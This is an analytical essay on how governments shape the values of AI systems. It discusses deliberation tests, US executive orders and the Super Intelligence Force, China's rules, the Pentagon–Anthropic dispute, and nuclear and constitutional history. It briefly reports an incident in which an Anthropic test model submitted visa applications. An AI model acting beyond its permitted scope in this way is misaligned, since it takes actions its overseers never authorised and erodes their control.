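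Many people may not want to reflect on their values. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people with superintelligent advisers could do the same. Great wealth would not necessarily make people altruistic either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% return.

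The case against convergence is strongest if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, a premise the essay takes from an earlier one in the same series. If many different futures would be nearly as good as the best, people could disagree a great deal without losing much.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people who still disagree. Suppose most people want a familiar kind of good life, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other galaxy within reach, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted.

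Trade works less well when both sides want as much as possible of the same resources. If two groups each hold half, and each values only its own use of them, each gets 50% of the value it would get from controlling everything. If both consider some shared use 80% as good as their own, putting everything into that use gives each of them 80%. People who want lives of bliss and people who want lives of wisdom might share a society that had both. Two groups devoted to different gods probably couldn't, even though their views look more alike. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a harder dispute, between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who want very different beings to succeed humanity. Both want to avoid catastrophe, but they may disagree profoundly about what should follow.

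Threats could ruin the bargaining. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. Majority rule could also prevent good trades if the majority banned things it cared little about but a minority valued highly.

Concentrated power is a further obstacle, because trade helps a moral view only if someone who holds it has something to bargain with. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the correct view and act on it. A randomly chosen cabinet of 20 would have about a 2% chance of including such a person, an assembly of 500 would have about a 39% chance, and a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include several. Real cabinets aren't random samples, and MacAskill suspects the people who rise to supreme power are worse than average.

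These arguments raised MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put its expected value at less than 1% of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5% to 10%. Both figures are personal judgements, but the increase reflects how much he thinks trade could achieve without agreement on values.

### Five tests of careful deliberation

If careful people may still disagree, unanimity is a poor sign that a government has deliberated well. A better sign is that it gave itself a fair chance to find its mistakes and left others able to correct them. The five tests below are this reference's own. They draw on the works above, but none of those authors proposes them as a set.

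1. **Time.** Could the people deciding hear objections and change the text before it took effect, and could they extend the deadline? Ord's demand for confidence before irreversible action implies this. Since AI may speed up thinking, chances to revise matter more than months.
2. **Information.** Did they know how the AI would behave under the text, especially in disputed cases? Fred chose the wrong box because he lacked one fact.
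3. **Breadth of views.** Did people with different moral outlooks influence the result, and did anyone speak for those who can't speak for themselves? Moorhouse and MacAskill note that chickens can't organise or strike, and that people could design digital minds never to complain.
4. **Freedom to contradict the leader.** Could people object without fear, and did the leader have to answer? MacAskill told Wiblin that people with total power are less likely to reflect well on their values, and Wiblin added that they lose the pushback that sharpens ideas.
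5. **Reversibility.** Could a later body with different views actually change the decision? Hanson's pause would fail if a small group could veto its end.

Passing all five would not prove that the values were right, and two governments could pass and still choose differently.

In a hypothetical case, a prime minister gives a cabinet of 20 a 60-page model specification for AI that will run the ministries and assist the army. The prime minister's staff wrote the specification in private. The ministers meet twice, approve it after two weeks and put it into effect a month later. They can amend it by simple majority.

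The cabinet had too little time. Nobody outside the prime minister's office had seen an earlier version of the text, and two meetings left little chance to send it back. Two weeks might have been plenty for a final decision if a public commission had already spent two years revising drafts. The ministers also lacked information. They read the text but saw no tests of what the AI would do if, for example, the prime minister ordered it to ignore a court.

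The decision fails on breadth because all 20 ministers belong to one party and none was asked to consider the interests of digital minds. It also fails on contradiction because the prime minister can dismiss anyone who objects, so even a unanimous vote would reveal little about what the ministers thought.

Reversibility is harder to judge. A later cabinet could formally change the specification in an afternoon, but if the text tells the AI to obey the prime minister, the cabinet might need the prime minister's permission in practice. An easy amendment rule would also let a later cabinet delete any protections in the text. The specification would be safer if a cabinet could easily revise the rules for the AI but not easily abolish the right to revise them.

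Suppose instead that the specification lapses after two years unless the legislature renews it, and that the AI reliably stops acting on it when it lapses. If the hasty cabinet had a 40% chance of making a serious mistake, the expected duration of harm would be 0.8 years. If a careful commission had only a 10% chance of making an equally serious mistake, but nobody could change its decision for a thousand years, the expected duration would be 100 years.

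## How do governments influence the values of AI systems now?

American companies still write their own model specifications, so the US government does not make the decision that the hypothetical cabinet made. Governments influence AI systems' values less directly, by setting conditions on the AI they buy, regulating services and pressuring developers. China goes furthest by prescribing values for every generative AI service offered to its public.

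### What Washington asks of AI companies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony for a similar order (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days' access to advanced models before release. The signed version cut this to a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Early access lets officials see how a model behaves but not choose its goals. Much of the order concerns computer security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists tasks such as protecting military information systems, some due within 30 days.

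The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises to control its models' behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. The promises are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding" and the text leaves open the possibility of making them law.

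Under the Accord, companies monitor the alignment of their models, particularly where a model might help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Checking alignment requires first deciding what the model should be aligned with. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. An auditor could therefore confirm that a model follows its specification without evaluating the specification itself.

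On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition by 28 November. The new name may be cosmetic, but the definition could determine which systems the law covers if Congress ever puts the Accord's steps into law.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said they would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical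 infrastructure and AI companies.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. The Force will also look for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter.

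The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers and, by the White House's account, discussed no new laws or rules. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". Only the last comes close to the question of long-run values, because controlling a model includes determining whom it obeys.

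The Force also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its duties include advising on legal proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

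Members of the Force met the Accord's signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that each company should have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The second date is 12 days before the Force's 120 days expire, so if the companies meet it and the Force uses all its time, they will have chosen their minimum standards before the government says what it wants from them.

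### Rules about truth and ideology

The clearest American attempt to prescribe a model's values is the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It set out two principles for the language models that agencies buy, which it called truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order accompanied an AI Action Plan, which Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) summarised as requiring the frontier models that the government buys to reflect "objective truth".

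Trump made the decision. The White House had invited public comments on the wider plan, but not on the text of the order. The Office of Management and Budget took 141 days to write guidance for agencies, which it published in December 2025. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts and collect documents from suppliers, including a description of the model and an acceptable use policy. Suppliers can meet many of these requirements by disclosing how their models work, without changing them.

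Truth-seeking is a reasonable standard for factual questions, but it can't settle disputes about values. For example, a model can accurately report how many people die waiting for a kidney, but such facts don't determine whether people should be free to sell one. Neutrality doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone still has to decide which views are respectable enough for the model to present.

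In December 2025, another order extended the idea from federal purchases to state law. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, including any that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" (Federal Register, 2025). He had to consult four of the president's advisers but was not required to consult state officials, who would know best why their states had passed the laws.

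A later president could revoke either order in a day. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of President Biden's AI policies among Trump's achievements and says he removed them immediately on returning to office.

Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI, anyone who offers such a service to the public must uphold "core socialist values". The Communist Party announced these 12 values in 2012, and they include patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Providers must also prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published a draft in April 2023 and took comments for a month. It issued the final text with six other government bodies in July.

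The final text was easier to comply with than the draft, which required generated content to be true and accurate, something no developer could guarantee. The final version instead requires companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempts systems that the public can't use. The regulator kept the requirement about socialist values, which it apparently wasn't willing to reconsider.

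The measures have no expiry date, although they are called interim. The agencies that wrote them can amend them, but no opposition party can win an election and repeal them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clashed over who may limit the military's use of AI. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

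Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. It refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement respected similar limits.

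Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month while the case continued. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, which kept the company out of Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling settled the dispute, and O'Brien still mentioned the legal fight in June.

Both sides had serious arguments. The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law, rather than Anthropic's unelected directors, should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a supplier with a veto over missions is itself a danger. Amodei argued that the law hasn't caught up with AI. For example, agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, which AI could combine into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. This is a good reason for new legislation, but the government settled the matter by ultimatum, without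 a vote in Congress.

### How fuller control could arrive

Government control could grow in modest steps. Suppose the companies agree on minimum standards in January, the government then buys only from companies that meet them, and Congress later makes them compulsory. If officials next ask auditors to check whom a model obeys, the state will control an important part of the model's specification without anyone having voted on the whole arrangement. Kupor already wants the government to verify companies' safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Part-ownership, which Deutscher reported as a possibility, would give officials another way to gain control.

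Government purchasing rules can also affect the models that everyone else uses. Suppose a company would spend $50 million a year to offer a separate model for federal agencies, but would lose $20 million a year in sales if it sold the federal version to everyone. It would save $30 million a year by selling all its customers a model with the values the government chose.

A crisis could bring control much faster. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work, and Pentagon officials threatened to use it against Anthropic. It is doubtful whether the act allows a government to make a company retrain a model, but a president might act first and leave the courts to decide afterwards. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later.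 Truman gave the mills back, but a government that seized an AI company could keep a copy of its model's weights after returning the company.

So far, incidents have led to demands for information rather than seizures. According to Stan, the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, and the Force's leaders responded by warning companies not to delay reporting such incidents. This fits the gradual route to government control, but the record would look the same before a crisis that led to a seizure.

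If a government takes control of AI gradually, people have many chances to object, but each step may seem too small to be worth fighting. Everyone would notice a sudden takeover, but hardly anyone would have time to influence it. A sudden takeover would also resemble the hurried project that MacAskill and Hadshar expect a government to set up if a company reaches AGI first.

### Should the government own the developers?

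The economic case for nationalisation starts from the fact that a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose releasing a model would earn $20 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $50 billion, so the release is a bad idea. But a company worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of only $10 billion, so it would expect to profit from the release. A public owner should count all the damage. It could also stop American developers from racing one another, and citizens could vote the government out of office.

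If a government owned the leading AI developer, it would be regulating itself. Officials who had staked their reputations on a system might be slow to admit that it was unsafe. Each new administration could rewrite the system's values to suit its supporters, and customers who disliked the result would have fewer alternatives. There are milder remedies than government ownership. Congress could require developers to insure against catastrophes, and Kupor points out that product liability and corporate responsibility laws already exist. But liability law works poorly for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay.

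Private ownership also means that somebody outside the government can refuse an improper order. If six developers each had an independent 20% chance of refusing, there would be a 74% chance that at least one refused, which would probably alert the public. But the chance that all six refused would be less than one in 10,000, so the government would almost certainly find a willing supplier. The Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI within hours, though OpenAI said it had kept similar limits. A single nationalised developer would be more likely to stop the order altogether if its managers were as willing to refuse as private ones, but they would probably be less willing because the government could dismiss them.

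Who must consent to changes in an AI system's specification matters more for long-run values than who owns the developer. A state-owned developer that needed the legislature's approval for such changes could restrain a president more than a private developer that accepted whatever contract terms the president's officials wrote.

### How careful were these decisions?

None of these decisions clearly passes all five tests of careful deliberation, and they fail different ones. China's regulators allowed more time for deliberation than Trump did with the July 2025 order, by publishing a draft and revising it after hearing comments. The June 2026 order also changed, but in private and in a way that suited developers. Anthropic had three days to answer Hegseth's ultimatum, although the two sides had been negotiating for much longer.

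The rules provide little information because phrases such as "objective truth" and "core socialist values" state an aim without showing how a model would handle a hard case. Officials may learn more about how models behave from the Force's study, but the companies' deadline for standards comes first.

The Force does best on breadth of consultation, at least on paper. Consumer groups and religious organisations may well raise moral questions that computer-security experts would not. But consulting these groups does not guarantee that they influence the result, and all four of the Force's leaders are presidential appointees. None of them has the job of representing the opposition, people abroad or digital minds.

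Anthropic showed that an American company can contradict the president and take him to court. A Chinese developer that tried the same would be far less likely to win. But the dispute did Anthropic serious harm, and its competitors saw this. Michael, whose department blacklisted the company, is now designing the system developers will use to report faults in their models to the government. A developer might hesitate to report a fault to officials who can also cancel its contracts.

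The American orders do best on reversibility, because companies replace their models every few months and a president can replace an order at any time. That is also the main reason not to infer too much from how the officials behind the orders behaved, since it can be sensible to make reversible decisions quickly and correct them later. The officials were also mostly thinking about procurement, security and the next election, and little evidence suggests that any of them believed they were choosing values for the far future.

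A rough calculation shows that one hasty decision is weak evidence of how a government would handle a permanent choice. Suppose that governments that would be careful with permanent choices still rush 70% of their reversible ones, while governments that would be careless with permanent choices rush 90%. Someone who initially thinks the two types are equally likely should raise the probability of the careless type from 50% to only 56% after seeing one rushed decision. Four independent rushed decisions would raise it to 73%. The American decisions aren't independent, though, because they came from the same president and many of the same advisers, so they should count for less.

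The present record is better evidence about who would take part in the decision. If AI progress were very fast, a government would have little time to create new institutions, and a permanent decision might fall to a body much like the Force, made up of a few senior officials reporting to the president with a deadline of about four months.

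## How did governments decide when they held comparable power?

In 1945 a few senior officials decided in less than four months how the United States would use the atomic bomb. The American nuclear monopoly, from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, is the closest historical match for the power that transformative AI might give a government. Writing a constitution is the closest match for choosing lasting values.

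### The decision to use the bomb

Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945. As a senator he had asked what the army was building at its secret plants, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had persuaded him to stop asking. Stimson gave him a full briefing on the atomic bomb on 25 April, 103 days before the United States destroyed Hiroshima with one. Congress had funded the project, which cost roughly $2 billion, but Stimson had told only a handful of its leaders what the money was for.

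In May, Stimson set up an Interim Committee to advise the president. According to the Nuclear Museum, its official task covered wartime controls, publicity, post-war research and legislation. The task did not include deciding whether to use the bomb, and the members mostly assumed that the United States would. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists the members as Stimson, his deputy, three scientific administrators, one official each from the navy and the State Department, and James Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state. Four physicists advised them, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb's design. Executives from four companies that had helped to build the bomb attended on 1 June. Nobody represented Congress or any other country.

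The idea of demonstrating the bomb somewhere harmless came up over lunch on 31 May, but the committee didn't pursue it. On 11 June seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, made a full case for a demonstration in what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust that international control would require. The committee's four physicists, writing as its Science Panel (1945), replied five days later. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, but they recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and asking how to cooperate on it.

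According to Atomic Archive, the committee sided with the panel against a demonstration on 21 June. It wanted the bomb used as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. It reduced the advice about allies to a suggestion that Truman mention a new weapon when he met them in July. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that even then Truman avoided telling the Soviet Union clearly about the bomb.

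Two other objections had no effect. Ralph Bard, the navy's representative on the committee, had second thoughts and on 27 June asked that Japan be given two or three days' warning. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb programme, collected 70 signatures on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition went through army channels and reached Stimson's office on 1 August, but Truman was at a conference in Germany and almost certainly never saw it.

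One objection did change the plan, and it came from Stimson, who, unlike Szilard, had the authority to reject a target. A committee of scientists and air force officers had put Kyoto on the target list, and Stimson removed it because of its cultural importance. Nagasaki took its place, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office.

On 25 July the army ordered crews to drop further bombs as they became available, so the attack on Nagasaki on 9 August needed no new decision. The next day Truman ordered that nobody drop another without his express approval. Presidents have kept that personal control ever since. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that an American president can still order a nuclear launch alone, while some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

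Fear of a German bomb had driven the project for years. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), this fear was mistaken, because Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942 after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years. Once Germany surrendered, the deadline became the invasion of Japan, which the army planned for November 1945. This deadline was more real, since the war was killing people every day. But a warning of two or three days would have caused little delay. The better argument against a warning was that the bomb might fail or that Japan might move prisoners of war into the target area.

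### Control at home and abroad

The slowest and most open decision of the period was who would run atomic energy inside the United States. In October 1945 the army's supporters in Congress introduced a bill that would have given soldiers a large role. About thirty scientists went to Washington to campaign against it, giving interviews and speeches and lobbying legislators. Congress eventually passed a rival bill that put a civilian commission in charge, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

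Ten months of public argument therefore changed the result, though secrecy still did some damage. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war to go on cooperating on atomic energy, but most policymakers, and at first Truman, didn't know about the agreement. The Act then stopped most of the cooperation, and few of the legislators who voted for it knew they were breaking a promise to Britain.

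Deliberation about international control was more confused. At his last cabinet meeting, on 21 September 1945, Stimson argued for approaching the Soviet Union. He said the secret of the bomb would come out on its own, according to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945). Dean Acheson of the State Department agreed, but Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, did not. Some of those present thought Stimson wanted to hand the bomb to the Soviets. In a discussion that the State Department recorded in October, James Forrestal, the navy secretary, asked whether the country was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

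In January 1946 Byrnes asked Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority, to oversee a plan. Their consultants, led by Oppenheimer, finished it in March. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain much by seizing those on its soil. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end.

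The plan relied partly on "denaturing", mixing reactor fuel with another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb. Denaturing does not work well enough, and other scientists objected soon after reading the plan. Oppenheimer had to teach most of his colleagues the physics, so few of them could have challenged him.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present American policy to the United Nations, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch appointed friends who knew little about atomic energy and refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. On 14 June he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The earlier plan had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, no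 Security Council veto on atomic matters, and a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything significant.

The Soviet Union replied five days later with a proposal to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and keep the veto. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. The introduction to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* treats the American plan as a serious attempt, but one historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite considers it obvious propaganda.

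Zaidi and Dafoe think the attempt would have failed even with better policymaking, for several reasons:

- **The order of steps.** Any gradual plan left one side exposed along the way. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, compared Baruch's version to a card game in which the Soviets had to show their only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium supplies, before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.
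- **Inspection.** Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned where to aim an attack on the Soviet programme. Stalin would not have accepted them.
- **Weak support.** Many American officials wanted the bomb to defend Europe and expected to stay ahead for years. Stalin had committed himself to building his own after August 1945.

But poor information did affect what American officials thought they were giving up. In January 1946 military planners assumed they had 196 bombs, when the United States had about seven. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, dismissed Soviet industry as backward and thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than five years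 later, which surprised most of the officials responsible for predicting it.

### The hydrogen bomb

After Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949, his officials began to argue about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Oppenheimer chaired the civilian commission's General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers. Eight of its members met on 29 and 30 October and unanimously opposed a crash programme. Six wrote that the United States should never build the weapon and that it might become an instrument of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, thought it evil in any light and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

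The civilian commission then split three to two against a crash programme. Truman handed the question to Acheson, now secretary of state; Lilienthal, now chair of the commission; and Louis Johnson, the defence secretary. Acheson and Johnson favoured going ahead. The three met Truman on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and Truman said there was no choice. The meeting took about seven minutes, and he announced the decision the same day, 130 days after he had announced the Soviet test.

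Truman had more expert advice on this question than on Hiroshima, and the advisers had considered the moral issues directly. On the five tests of careful deliberation, the decision does fairly well on time and on freedom to object. It does badly on breadth, because secrecy limited the debate to people with security clearances. Reporters knew about the debate, but the public could not read the scientists' reasons until the government declassified them in the 1970s.

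Truman may still have been right. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since before 1949. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But Truman didn't test this by making the offer Fermi and Rabi had suggested. He also faced no immediate technical deadline, since nobody in January 1950 knew how to make the weapon work. The United States tested one in November 1952 and the Soviet Union followed. By 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads.

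### Writing a constitution in four months or nine days

The delegates who wrote the US Constitution met in Philadelphia from 25 May to 17 September 1787. Fifty-five attended at some point, all of them white men, and they agreed to keep their debates secret. Congress had asked them only to revise the Articles of Confederation, but they wrote a replacement.

After weeks of debate over how to divide power between large and small states, the delegates to the US Constitutional Convention made part of their answer permanent. On 15 September 1787, two days before they signed the Constitution, they agreed that no amendment could take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. James Madison's notes record that the motion passed without debate because the small states had been quietly complaining. Virginia then had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. At the 2020 census, California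 had almost 70 times as many as Wyoming, and each still has two senators.

The constitution of Japan took far less time to draft. In early February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the American occupation, decided that the Japanese government's proposals were too timid. His staff wrote a replacement between 4 and 12 February. About two dozen people took part, including Beate Sirota, aged 22, who drafted the guarantees of women's rights. MacArthur hurried partly to keep other governments out of the decision, because an international commission that included the Soviet Union was about to meet and could claim a say.

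The Japanese ministers had expected to discuss their own draft on 13 February but received an American one instead. The process then slowed. Japan held an election in April, the first in which women could vote, and the new parliament debated the text for months. Its additions included a right to a minimum standard of living. The constitution took effect in May 1947, and nobody amended it for more than 75 years.

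For *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (2009), Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount took a random sample of 150 constitutions written since 1789 and could date the start and end of the process for 148. The process took 16 months on average, with a median of 10 months and a standard deviation of 22, so a few very slow cases pull the average up. By their count, Japan took eight months. The United States took nearly 13 months from the opening of the convention to the ninth state's ratification, which was enough to bring the text into force. Measured this way, the two cases are proportionally much closer than nine days and four months.

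A longer process is not always a more careful one. Myanmar's generals took 17 years to produce the 2008 constitution and kept the work secret. King Carol of Romania took about two weeks to produce one in 1938, including a referendum in which people voted aloud under a state of siege. Ginsburg and colleagues suspect, though only from anecdotes, that both extremes are more common outside democracies. A very fast process gives the public no time to organise, and people stop paying attention to a very slow one. Ginsburg and Bisarya write that time pressure can force drafters to agree but can also divide them.

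Drafting time also excludes the thinking done beforehand. MacArthur's staff borrowed from other constitutions and had studied a draft by a private group of Japanese scholars. The Philadelphia delegates had seen a decade of experiments with state constitutions. A government choosing values for transformative AI would have much less experience to draw on, so a decision it drafted in nine days would rest on a good deal less thought than the one MacArthur's staff drafted.

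### Does the process change the result?

Ginsburg and colleagues found less evidence than they had hoped on whether constitution-writers favour their own institution. They scored constitutions on 21 possible powers of a legislature. Constitutions that an executive had written or controlled averaged 0.30, compared with 0.37 where a legislature was in charge and 0.38 where voters had elected a special assembly, a gap of about one and a half powers. Executives seemed to favour their own institution, but legislators did not.

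A head of government is likely to control the drafting of a model specification. If the same tendency holds, the specification would give that leader somewhat more authority and give less to everyone who might check that leader. A gap of one or two powers is modest in a national constitution, but it could have a much larger effect if one of those powers were the right to command the AI.

Constitutions that voters approved in a referendum also contained more rights of almost every kind. But Ginsburg and colleagues warn against reading either result as causal. Leaders who already want a liberal constitution may be more willing to hold a referendum, and leaders who want to dominate parliament may prefer to draft the constitution themselves.

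Case studies are just as mixed. Thailand's 1997 constitution came out of wide public consultation, but few people defended it when the army overthrew it in 2006. Ugandans who took part in making their constitution were no more likely to support it than those who didn't. Germany and Japan have done well with constitutions shaped largely by foreign occupiers or small elites. Japan is the best counterexample to the idea that haste must produce bad values, though one success chosen with hindsight can't show that its method was likely to succeed.

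### Three days in September 2001

Even a large elected body can decide quickly in an emergency. On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. The Senate passed the resolution by 98 votes to none and the House by 420 to 1. Barbara Lee, who cast the only vote against it, warned that it could lead to an open-ended war. President George W. Bush signed the resolution on 18 September.

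Congress did make one important change when the leaders of both parties refused the White House's request for power to pre-empt any future act of terrorism. But they set no expiry date and didn't say where the war could be fought. Later presidents used the resolution against groups that did not exist in 2001, including Islamic State, and in countries nobody had mentioned in the debate.

In December 2025, Congress repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war in Iraq but left the 2001 resolution in force. Congress had passed that resolution after about three days of deliberation, and it had since provided legal authority for 24 years. Any Congress could have repealed it, but only with the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and members would have risked blame for the next attack.

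### When did dissent make a difference?

Someone raised the main objection in nearly all of these cases, and the objection often proved correct. Franck's group predicted the arms race, and Lee predicted the open-ended war. But the objectors differed in how much power they had to stop a decision. Szilard and the General Advisory Committee could only advise people who were free to ignore them. Stimson had the authority to remove Kyoto from the target list, and the scientists who opposed the army's bill in 1945 could appeal to voters and to legislators who needed votes. At Philadelphia, George Mason asked for a bill of rights, and not one state delegation supported him. But the states still had to ratify the text, several objected to the omission, and the first ten amendments followed in 1791.

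Small groups made most of the decisions, usually because of secrecy. In the 2001 vote, by contrast, more than 500 elected officials took part in public, but they still took only three days because they were frightened and few wanted to seem reluctant. Involving more people in the other decisions would not by itself have made those decisions careful.

These cases almost certainly exaggerate how often hurried decisions have lasting effects, because people study the ones that lasted and rarely study the ones that later governments reversed. The cases do show that a hurried decision can last a long time even when nobody intends it to. Truman's order of 10 August 1945 and the resolution of 2001 each responded to the events of a single week.

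### American restraint during the monopoly

The most encouraging evidence is that Truman did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when the United States could have done so without fear of a nuclear reply. Several generals wanted to attack, and some intellectuals agreed. According to a member of his audience, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for attacking before the Soviets had the bomb, because a later war between two nuclear powers would be far worse. Truman's government at least offered to give up its nuclear monopoly.

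Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the restraint partly to values and politics. Americans were tired of war, and some policymakers thought an unprovoked attack would violate their country's principles. Others believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union. These reasons give some hope that a democracy would not abuse a decisive lead.

But the United States also held back partly because officials thought the Soviet bomb was many years away. Reliable news of its progress might have given supporters of a preventive war the argument they needed. The American arsenal was also small, with fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and the Red Army could have overrun much of Europe in response to an attack. Attacking would have meant killing huge numbers of people without being sure of winning. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine a project that could disarm its rivals without bloodshed. Its leaders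 would have much less reason to hold back, so the restraint of the 1940s is only weak evidence of what they would do.

### How far does the nuclear analogy go?

Gibbons accepts the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons where it highlights the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. But today that person is often the head of a company. Governments built and owned the first bombs, while private firms build the most capable AI and release it to the public, where other people may use it to cause harm. A government that took over an AI project would therefore inherit systems, staff and customers it hadn't chosen, which Truman never had to do.

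An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that people overstate many of the differences, including the role of private profit, and that the main lesson of the Manhattan Project is how much influence scientists have. The record only partly supports that lesson, because scientists had a great deal of influence in 1946, when the debate was public, but very little in June 1945 and January 1950, when the government deliberated in secret.

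Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how much extra capability is worth. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes the value of nuclear weapons as binary, since even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value rises continuously. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country gains little from more bombs once it can retaliate after any attack, and they see no obvious point at which AI's strategic value levels off. American and Soviet leaders could eventually decide that they had enough bombs, but an AI project's leaders might always see a reason to postpone questions about values until after the next system.

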